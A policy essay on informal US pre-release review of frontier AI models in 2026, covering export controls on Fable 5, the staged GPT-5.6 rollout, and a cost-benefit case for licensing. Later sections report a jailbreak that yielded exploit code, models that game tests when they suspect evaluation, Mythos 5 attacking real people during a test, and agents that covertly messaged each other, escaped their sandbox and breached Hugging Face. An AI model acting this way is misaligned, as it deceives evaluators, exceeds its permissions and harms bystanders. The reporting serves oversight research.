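Congress has passed none of these plans. But in the summer of 2026, the White House used a voluntary program and an existing power over exports to influence when two leading developers released their models and which customers got them first.

### An order that disclaims licensing

That spring, Kevin Hassett spoke of models being "proven safe" before release, which suggested something like drug approval. By the time the Office of the National Cyber Director briefed developers in May, officials were planning a voluntary framework, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026). The Next Web reports that a mandatory 90-day review had become a voluntary 30-day window. Officials argued for weeks over how restrictive the program should be, which delayed the order.

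President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. Its text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could:

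- ask the government whether a model is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public could wait longer. The definition depends only on hacking ability, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

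The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This is the White House's clearest denial that it licenses AI. But other clauses preserve agencies' existing legal powers, so the Commerce Department kept its power over exports. They also prevent anyone from enforcing the order against the government in court, so a developer could not sue the government for violating this disclaimer.

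Developers also had practical reasons to take part. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues advised clients of the law firm Skadden that the order has no penalties for staying out. But they warned that companies that stayed out might find it harder to win government contracts or be chosen as trusted partners.

### The directive against Fable 5

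Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model, a week later, on June 9. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that blocked many requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organizations for defensive security work.

On the evening of June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for the company. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

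The department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. The requirement takes effect at once, without public comment. Officials have often used these letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* says the firm knows of no earlier use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

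Lawyers disagree about whether the department had this power. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay, examines the letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied to foreign nationals from every country. The essay mainly questions whether using a model counts as an export. Under the rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is an export to that person's home country. But a Fable user sees the model's answers, not its weights or code, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

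The department could reply that foreign companies can use a model's answers to train a copy through distillation. According to the essay, this would probably not be enough, because the rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable code as an export, even though a skilled programmer can, with much work, reconstruct the original from it.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal basis at least plausible. Export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, such as cyberattack tools, and some of a model's answers might qualify as such information. That would support controls on dangerous answers more easily than a ban on all foreign access. Rozenshtein notes that in January the House passed a bill extending export controls to remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought existing law fell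 short. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on June 23, but the government lifted the restriction a week later, so the legal question may remain undecided.

### What triggered it and how it ended

The directive followed a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors. They had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got around its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

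David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the government's side. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Sacks described the jailbreak as serious enough to help make a cyber weapon work.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the vulnerabilities as minor and already known, and reports that the government gave only verbal evidence. The company later tested eight other models, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, and found that all could produce the same exploit demonstration. If those tests are right, the restriction did very little to limit what attackers could do and was a false refusal. The government has not published evidence that would let outsiders check either account.

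According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong, which makes it harder to see why the old ones justified a shutdown.

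On June 26 the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the restrictions on both models. A licence was "no longer required", according to the letter to Anthropic quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). DW reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and address them. Anthropic also promised to expand the government's early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to provide staff to work alongside government testers and computing power for government research.

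Before the launch, Anthropic had worked for weeks with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers to look for weaknesses in Fable 5's safeguards. Taking part in this voluntary testing gave the company no assurance that the model could stay on the market.

### GPT-5.6 and the choice of customers

Two White House offices then asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials made the request because the model's abilities were comparable to those of Mythos.

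OpenAI agreed, and began a limited preview on June 26. Based on its own tests, it had not put GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, in its highest category of cyber risk. Sol found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, along with some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own.

Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the customer list. OpenAI wrote in its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI described sending names to officials, who gave feedback. But according to Quartz (2026), chief executive Sam Altman told employees in a memo that the government was approving customers one by one. If OpenAI could not add a customer when an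 official objected, the government was in effect approving customers even under the process OpenAI described.

OpenAI had expected to stagger the release, but not to need approval for each customer or to start with only about 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). It objected to making the process permanent because the restrictions kept the model from many people who needed it, including those who defend computer systems. In July the White House cleared a wider launch after technical tests and talks with OpenAI executives, DW reported, citing Axios.

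Choosing which customers get a model first can reduce risk, because security teams get time to fix their software before attackers can use the same model. It also gives officials influence over competition. A security company with early access can offer its clients something an excluded rival cannot, and the rival may never learn why it was left out.

### A framework that only participants could read

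Officials finished the voluntary framework by the order's August 1 deadline. A White House official confirmed this but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details when the White House invited companies to a briefing on August 4.

The White House did not plan to publish the framework, and only participating companies would receive the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The AI Now Institute names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among them. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that smaller AI companies complained. Larch, the fictional developer, could ask the government whether its model was covered, but if it had not been at the briefing, it would have to decide whether to take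 part without knowing the terms.

Five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner, also asked the administration to explain its standards. Their letter requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). On September 9, more than two dozen organizations from the left and right asked President Trump to release the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the effort, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). The coalition's letter thanked the administration for its work on AI but insisted that the review process be public (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

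The nonprofit Protect Democracy had already sued federal agencies for information about the framework (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed basic facts outsiders did not know, such as which models the framework covers and whether developers may share them with foreign governments. No public version of the framework appears to have been released by early December.

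Some secrecy is reasonable, because if the government published its hacking tests, developers could train models to pass them and attackers would learn which weaknesses worry officials most. But this doesn't justify hiding the deadlines, the rules on who may take part, or the way to contest a decision. The senators suggested a public answer with a classified annex, which would let the government publish these deadlines and rules while keeping the tests secret.

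### The September accord and its auditors

On September 29 the White House and six companies signed a voluntary safety accord, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Duball describes a four-point plan based on independent audits and "robust internal controls", and sees it as a continuation of self-regulation (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

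The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies and the chairs of the administration's AI task force agreed on the first ones. By December 31 each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same, according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports further dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

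Missing a deadline carries no penalty, and none of the reported terms makes a release depend on the auditor's findings. The accord is therefore a promise to be audited and doesn't require approval before release. It could still support such a requirement later if officials started treating a poor audit as a reason to restrict a model.

### Applying the three questions

The order, the Fable directive and the GPT-5.6 request give different answers to the three questions that separate a disclosure duty from a licence.

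| | Order 14409 as written | Fable 5 after June 12 | GPT-5.6 in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens if officials do nothing? | The developer may release | Foreign nationals stay cut off | OpenAI may lawfully release, but had agreed to wait |
| Who has to prove what? | Nobody has to prove anything | Anthropic had to satisfy the Commerce Department, with no published standard to meet | OpenAI had to settle officials' security concerns |
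| May officials refuse because of the danger? | No | Yes, on national security grounds | They asked for limits without a formal order |

The Fable directive was literally a licence requirement, since Anthropic needed an export licence to serve foreign users. But it applied only to Anthropic and came three days after release, so it worked as a stop order. Other developers did not have to apply before releasing their models.

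The review of GPT-5.6 was closer to a de facto licence. OpenAI may not have been able to refuse in practice, because it had good reason to think that refusing could hurt its business. The government had shut down a competitor's best models less than two weeks before officials made their request. Altman also discussed GPT-5.6 with Lutnick, whose department had ordered the shutdown. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

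Some evidence suggests the review was voluntary in practice. OpenAI had been working with the government on the release since before the Fable directive, and it described its participation as voluntary. Officials supported its plan for a wider launch, provided further tests raised no concerns. No developer is publicly known to have refused such a request, so it is unclear what would happen to one that did.

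Early testing by a government does not have to work like a licence. Levi and colleagues point out that Britain's AI Security Institute also tests frontier models before release on a voluntary basis. In the United States, the threat of export controls put pressure on developers to accept the results. Approval regulation, as Carpenter and Ezell describe it, combines the power to require tests with the power to refuse release because of the results. The order gives officials neither power, but the threat of export controls could get them something close to both.

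### Is an informal gate worse than a legal one?

Both opponents and supporters of licensing have criticized the White House's approach. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, described an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules or firm limits on state power, according to Roytburg and Nolan.

In *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) calls the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise" and argues that it might be worse than an FDA for AI. Londoño also dislikes FDA-style approval and expects any such agency to be open to political pressure. But an agency created by Congress has defined powers and must give reasons that companies and scientists can challenge. Anthropic instead had to negotiate in private over a decision it had no reason to expect.

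Londoño also infers that companies who avoid the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. The Fable case is weak evidence for this, because Anthropic had taken part in government testing before the launch. The case better supports Londoño's complaint about unpredictability, since even a cooperative company could not tell what would make its model acceptable.

Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Third Way proposed its mandatory review for similar reasons.

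The informal approach is defended mainly because it is fast and easy to change. Officials had a framework 60 days after the order, while Senate talks on AI safety stalled. They restricted Fable 5 within three days of its release and restored it 18 days later. A new agency would need a statute, staff and probably months of rulemaking before it could make its first decision. If Sacks was right about the danger, that delay could have left a harmful tool in public use.

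The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise says voluntary review may help agencies find vulnerabilities and routes to abuse before a model reaches the public. It also warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria cover too few models, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. Flexible rules are also easier to correct, because officials who set a hacking threshold too low can raise it without asking Congress to amend a law.

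But the Fable directive also shows the risks of acting in haste. Officials meant to cut off foreign nationals, but American users lost access too because nobody had first established whether Anthropic could tell the two groups apart. Officials were also responding to a jailbreak that, according to Anthropic, produced results people could get from other models already on sale. Testing those models first would have shown whether the restriction would achieve anything.

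Congress could keep most of the speed without the secrecy. A statute could let officials suspend a model immediately in an emergency, then require them to publish their reasons within days and give the developer a prompt hearing. Courts already allow inspectors to seize diseased food before holding a hearing.

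## Which instrument stops more dangerous models

Officials can suspend a model in an emergency only after somebody has noticed the danger. The case for a permanent approval gate is that a reviewer should look for danger in every frontier model before release and hold back the ones that fail. It depends on four premises:

- Some models are dangerous enough to hold back.
- A review can tell which models those are.
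- Refusing permission prevents the harm.
- The harm avoided is worth more than the cost of delay, including the cost of refusing some safe models.

The argument fails if any of these premises is false. Requiring permission before release must also be better than a disclosure-only duty, which prevents some harm with less burden, and not just better than having no rule.

### A simple inequality

A gate does better than disclosure when

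p(s − q)H > D + (1 − p)fB

where

- p is the chance that a model is dangerous;
- s is the chance that the review catches a dangerous model;
- q is the chance that publication alone leads the developer to fix it;
- H is the harm a dangerous model would otherwise do;
- D is the extra cost of delay under a gate;
- f is the false-refusal rate, the share of safe models that the agency wrongly blocks;
- B is the benefit lost each time that happens.

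A gate prevents an average of psH in harm per model and disclosure prevents pqH, so the left side is the gate's advantage. The right side includes the loss from delay for every model, but the loss from false refusals only for safe models, which are a share 1 − p of the total.

Suppose, using invented figures, that p is 2 percent, s is 60 percent, q is 20 percent, H is $50 billion, D is $280 million, f is 5 percent and B is $2 billion. The left side comes to $400 million and the right side to $378 million, so the gate is slightly better. If s falls to 50 percent, the left side drops to $300 million and the gate becomes the worse choice.

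With the same figures, 20 of every 1,000 models would be dangerous. Requiring permission before release would stop 12 of them, and publishing impact statements would lead to fixes in 4. But the permission requirement would also block 49 of the 980 safe models, so about four out of five refusals would be mistakes.

A gate therefore stops more dangerous models whenever s is greater than q. That is probably true in practice, because a law can require both publication and approval and so keep most of the benefit of disclosure. The main exception would be if official approval made customers and developers less careful. It is harder to show that stopping the extra models is worth the cost, and in this example a small change to any one figure reverses the answer.

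| Figure | Value in the example | The gate loses if it is |
|---|---|---|
| p, chance of danger | 2% | below 1.9% |
| s, chance that review catches it | 60% | below 57.8% |
| q, chance that publication leads to a fix | 20% | above 22.2% |
| H, harm | $50 billion | below $47.3 billion |
| D, extra cost of delay | $280 million | above $302 million |
| f, false-refusal rate | 5% | above 6.1% |
| B, benefit lost | $2 billion | above $2.4 billion |

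The size of the harm matters most, because estimates of it differ so widely. If H were $1 trillion, a review that caught only 25 percent of dangerous models would still be worthwhile, with $1 billion on the left against $378 million on the right. People who expect a catastrophe can therefore support requiring permission even if they think the tests are poor, while those who mainly expect more ordinary cybercrime need good tests to justify it. But if review catches no more dangerous models than publication would have fixed, requiring permission is the worse choice however large the harm is.

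### Are some models dangerous enough?

The evidence of danger is strongest for hacking. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its upcoming Astra model might have reached a critical threshold for cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. These results don't show that the danger exists, but they are a reason for caution when the possible harm is so large.

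A regulator deciding whether to permit a model's release should consider how much danger the model adds to what people can already do. Guha and colleagues examined a much-publicized MIT exercise in which students with no scientific training used chatbots to learn about causing a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had suggested four pathogens and explained how to make them. Guha and colleagues found much the same pointers by browsing Wikipedia. They suggest that restricting access to laboratories and raw materials might be more effective than restricting models.

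The comparison used 2023 models, so it is weak evidence of how much current models help. But H in the inequality should still include only the harm that a model adds. If Anthropic was right that eight other models could produce the same exploit as Fable 5, withholding Fable 5 prevented very little harm.

### Can reviewers tell which models are dangerous?

Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that make approval work for drugs, then ask how far frontier AI meets them.

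| Condition | New drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | A molecule | A model that others can retrain or connect to new tools |
| Identifiable companies | Patents and applications reveal who they are | The leading developers are well known, but many other companies adapt and deploy their models |
| Measurable risks | Known side effects and large trials | Some harms that nobody has yet seen or imagined |
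| Visible tests | Hospitals, funders and the FDA know about trials | Developers can test in private |
| Visible development | Unapproved drugs are hard to sell through doctors and insurers | Suppliers of computing power may notice a large training run, but small ones are easier to hide |
| Supporting institutions | Doctors, insurers and courts | Similar institutions are still forming |

The biggest problem with requiring permission before release is the lack of measurable risks. FDA reviewers know that many drugs strain the liver, how to measure the strain and what usually follows. With AI, reviewers may be able to list the possible harms but not their probabilities, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. Carpenter and Ezell think the uncertainty goes deeper, because reviewers cannot even list all the harms. They compare red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model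 misbehave, with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices, because regulators had not imagined one.

The value of s therefore depends on the danger. An agency could probably measure how well Larch's model finds security holes, because testers can give it software with known flaws and count how many it finds. They can't test for a kind of harm that nobody has thought of. A gate that covers a few well-understood threats would have a higher s for those threats but would miss everything else.

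Customers can retrain a model after its review, which makes it harder for reviewers to learn from experience. The FDA can combine reports from thousands of patients because they all took the same drug, but reviewers may learn little about one adapted model from an incident with another.

An attack carried out with AI can also harm people who have never used the model, whereas a drug mostly harms the patients who take it. Carpenter and Ezell argue that this makes approval harder, because a model from a country with weak rules can do damage elsewhere. But harm to non-users also raises H, which strengthens the case for catching a dangerous model before release.

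Test scores can lead reviewers to refuse a safe model or approve a dangerous one. A model may look more capable than it is if its training data included the answers to a test. Guha and colleagues warn that a developer could also modify a model so that it fails a test of dangerous capabilities while keeping those capabilities.

Carpenter and Ezell still don't rule out approval. The FDA's system developed over most of a century, alongside advances in pharmacology and statistics. They suggest governments could learn from lighter rules first, but warn that the worst harms might happen during that time and be hard to recover from.

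### Models that suspect a test

Reviewers also need a model to behave in a test as it would in use. In December, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. In 96 percent of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

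Other models show the same tendency. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered the possibility that it was being tested in about 29 percent of transcripts. This percentage and the previous one come from different tests, so they do not measure a trend. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the US level within a few months.

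A model can suspect a test and still behave normally, but some evidence suggests that suspicion has begun to change behavior. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task on which it could cheat. It cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

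If models commonly behave better when they suspect they are being tested, an agency will approve some that later behave badly, and s will fall. Tests of what a model can do are less vulnerable to this problem than tests of how it tends to behave, although a model might also hide an ability by performing badly on purpose.

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake by excusing bad behavior because the model thought nothing was real. In July 2026, during an AISI hacking test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a software supply-chain attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would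 harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behavior as important evidence of a problem, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Unreliable tests also weaken disclosure, because a developer cannot publish or fix a danger that its tests miss, but they weaken the gate more. If test-aware models cut both s and q by a quarter, to 45 and 15 percent, the left side of the inequality would fall from $400 million to $300 million, while the costs on the right would not change. Disclosure would then be the better choice, even though it had also become less effective.

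Bengio and colleagues agree that reliable testing before release has become harder and that dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed. The Institute for Security and Technology still considers such tests necessary, but wants to rely more on gradual release, monitoring in use and repeated authorization. Those measures can detect changes in behavior after testing, as long as the developer still controls the model.

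### Harm before release

Blocking a release prevents only the harm that would have followed it. It would not have stopped the July attack on Hugging Face, which came from inside OpenAI's own research systems.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a series of tests that OpenAI began on July 8, in which tens of thousands of AI agents tried to exploit software flaws. Some agents were unintentionally given impossible tasks and began looking for ways to cheat. Although each agent was supposed to work alone, they discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared system for installing software. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the scoring worked, rather than to steal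 the answers.

METR, an independent evaluator, had three researchers at OpenAI for a total of six days. They had to leave much of the analysis of more than a thousand very long transcripts to AI agents that were often unreliable, so some of the numbers are approximate. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR was satisfied that the report discloses any removal that mattered to its conclusions.

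OpenAI's technical report attributes most of the attack to an internal research prototype "not intended for release", so a requirement to get permission before release would never have applied to that model. The attack also involved GPT-5.6 Sol. The White House was reviewing GPT-5.6 that summer, but the restrictions it sought concerned which customers could use the model, not OpenAI's internal use of it.

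Disclosure at release would also have missed the prototype. Even SB 53's summaries of internal risk, which are usually quarterly, would probably have come too late, because the attack was over within a week.

Neither instrument prevents harm that occurs before release, so such harm reduces the benefit of both. If a tenth of the $50 billion in harm in the invented example occurred before release, the gate's advantage would fall from $400 million to $360 million, less than the $378 million it costs. Refusing permission also prevents less harm if attackers can get a similar model that the gate does not cover.

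### Moving the gate earlier

Supporters of licensing reply that a law can require permission not only to release a model but also to train it or use it internally. But in the lead-up to the attack, according to OpenAI, agents first left messages for one another during training runs in May. An official reviewing the plans before those runs would have had no test results showing that this would happen. Approval before training might have helped only if it came with conditions on how OpenAI ran its laboratory.

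Officials could approve a model for internal use after training, when they would have a model to examine. But the attack happened during a test of what the models could do, which is the kind of test an agency would want before approving them. The agency would have to allow some testing before approval, so it would need rules on how to contain a model during the tests.

Such rules could have made a difference here. OpenAI's report describes several warnings:

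- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On June 27, a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were using the software system to communicate. The staff on call advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the test.
- On July 5, staff found that agents had taken control of the system, and they shut it down. Testing resumed on July 7, and the next day agents found another way out.

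If OpenAI's licence had required it to stop and notify the agency whenever an agent escaped its test environment, it would have had to do so about six weeks before the attack. Legislators could impose the same duty without licensing any model, but a licence would give the agency the power to suspend it if a developer ignored the duty. The law would have to mention internal models explicitly, since Europe's reporting rules may not cover the prototype, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

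The reply is therefore partly right. An earlier gate can prevent harm that a release gate misses, but mostly by supervising how developers work rather than by refusing permission for particular models. This supervision needs many staff. Carpenter and Ezell point out that US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. An AI agency would have far fewer companies to watch, but its inspectors would need to follow experiments that change every day.

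### What delay costs: the evidence from drugs

Nobody has measured the downsides of permanently requiring approval before AI models are released, but economists have studied the downsides of the FDA's approval requirement for drugs since the 1970s. They look for a "drug lag", the time patients wait for a useful medicine that people in other countries can already get.

The FDA's strongest success came under a simpler rule than its current one. Under a 1938 law, a company could start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the agency objected. In 1960, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly rejected the evidence for thalidomide, a sedative already sold in Europe, as inadequate. The drug caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide, but very few in the United States. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that new drugs work and to wait for the FDA's approval.

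Sam Peltzman's 1973 study, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, argued that the 1962 law did more harm than good. Companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the law and about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman attributed most of the drop to the law, after using data from before 1962 to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without it. The share of new drugs that were ineffective did not seem to fall after the law. Peltzman estimated that the net cost to patients was like a tax of 5 to 10 percent on their drug purchases.

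Critics pointed out that the number of new drugs had started falling before 1962, and that a simple count gives a minor variation on an old drug the same weight as a major advance. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which had looser rules in the 1960s. They found that new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during that decade and about threefold in Britain. Regulation probably caused only part of the American decline.

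The harm from delaying a particular drug is also hard to judge at the time. William Wardell, who popularized the idea of a drug lag, estimated that practolol, a heart drug sold in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year. In the mid-1970s, British doctors found that practolol damaged some patients' eyes and other organs, and its maker withdrew it from general use. It may still have saved more people than it hurt, but the delay also protected Americans from a danger nobody had known about. European governments later tightened their own rules, and Carpenter and Ezell note that many observers now consider those rules stricter than the FDA's. This suggests that those governments thought more caution was worth the delay.

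These studies show that false refusals and delay can cause large losses, but D and f for AI cannot be estimated from them. Drug reviews and trials take years, while the White House framework allows up to 30 days for early government access. But a leading AI model may have a serious rival within months, so even a short delay can take up much of the time when it is most valuable. Customers lose less from a delay if they can use a similar model in the meantime, but attackers can use that model too.

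Problems at the reviewing agency can also add to the delay. After the July incident, AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests. It could not resume most of its evaluations until around the start of October, according to its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If developers had needed those tests for approval, they would have had to wait even if their models were safe.

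An agency can reduce false refusals by making its test easier to pass, but it will then approve more dangerous models. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated the best balance for drug trials in a 2019 article, using data on how much harm different diseases do. The usual statistical standard allows a 2.5 percent chance of approving a drug that does not work. They found that about 25 percent would be better for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and has few treatments, while 1 to 2 percent would be better for prostate cancer.

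An AI agency would face the same choice without comparable data. In the invented example, a stricter test might raise s from 60 to 70 percent, but requiring permission would still beat disclosure only if the false-refusal rate stayed below about 11 percent. The agency could not easily check that rate, because it would rarely find out whether a model it had refused was safe.

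## Who controls the reviewer: capture and political pressure

The calculations in the previous section assumed that an agency with the power to refuse a model would use it for the public's benefit. Developers could gain or lose billions of dollars depending on the agency's decisions, and rivals and politicians also have reasons to influence those decisions.

### What counts as capture

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines capture as a result or process in which an industry deliberately and repeatedly turns regulation from serving the public to serving itself. The definition covers both how legislators write a law and how officials apply it. It also includes corrosive capture, in which companies weaken or remove a rule. Daniel Carpenter later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*.

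People often confuse capture with honest agreement. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the range of frequencies for broadcasting, which suited existing stations because it left less room for competitors. Scholars later called it a classic case of capture. But a study by David Moss and Jonathan Decker found no evidence that the stations had put improper pressure on the commission. Listeners and radio manufacturers had also wanted this decision. Moss and Carpenter use the case in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* to show how easily scholars overdiagnose capture.

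Relying on industry expertise is different from capture. The political scientist Nolan McCarty argues that regulators of a complicated industry may need information that only the companies have. Regulators may then make decisions that favor the companies even while doing their best for the public, and the result can still be better than a ban or no regulation.

Control by politicians is a separate problem. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that political appointees changed how the US mine safety agency enforced its rules, beyond any influence from mining companies. The Fable 5 directive would also count as political control, unless evidence emerged that a competitor had sought it for its own benefit.

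### Stigler's argument and a stricter test

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation for themselves and that it operates mainly for their benefit. A government can restrict entry to a business, which protects the companies already in it from new competitors. The gain to each company is large enough that companies organize to get it, while the cost to each customer is too small to fight over. Stigler's examples included occupational licences. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", although it became the standard reference for the idea.

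Stigler inferred the purpose of a regulation from its effects, so whoever gained had presumably wanted it. Carpenter and Moss object that every regulation benefits somebody, so this method will nearly always find a culprit. They ask anyone who alleges capture to provide:

- an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could show to be mistaken;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's;
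- proof that the industry acted with the intent of causing the shift, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

A motive for capture does not prove that capture occurred. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, because the commission that enforced it would come to adopt the railroads' view. Scholars often quote the letter as evidence of capture, but it only shows what Olney expected. Carpenter and Moss accept that their test may miss real cases, since companies rarely leave a record of their efforts to capture a regulator.

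They also distinguish weak capture, where the regulation still does more good than harm, from strong capture, where the public would be better off abolishing or completely replacing it. In the previous section's invented example, a gate did better than disclosure if reviewers caught at least 58 percent of dangerous models, and would do better than no rule at all if they caught at least 38 percent. Suppose pressure from developers lowered the rate from 60 to 50 percent and changed nothing else. The gate would be only weakly captured, but disclosure would now be better. Even weak capture can therefore change which instrument legislators should choose.

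### Have companies captured AI policy?

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports on 17 interviews held in January and February 2024 with AI policy experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. The researchers asked which channels of industry influence mattered most in AI policy. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models.

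| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Arguing that regulation would cost the United States a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Influence on academics | 10 | Funding laboratories and supplying computing power |
| Managing information | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
| Status | 7 | Officials deferring to well-known executives |
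| Influence on the media | 7 | Shaping how journalists cover AI |

Most interviewees did not think companies had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. When they described what capture would look like, most worried about weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars. This is some evidence against applying Stigler's theory to AI, although the sample was small and the interviews predated the state laws on frontier models.

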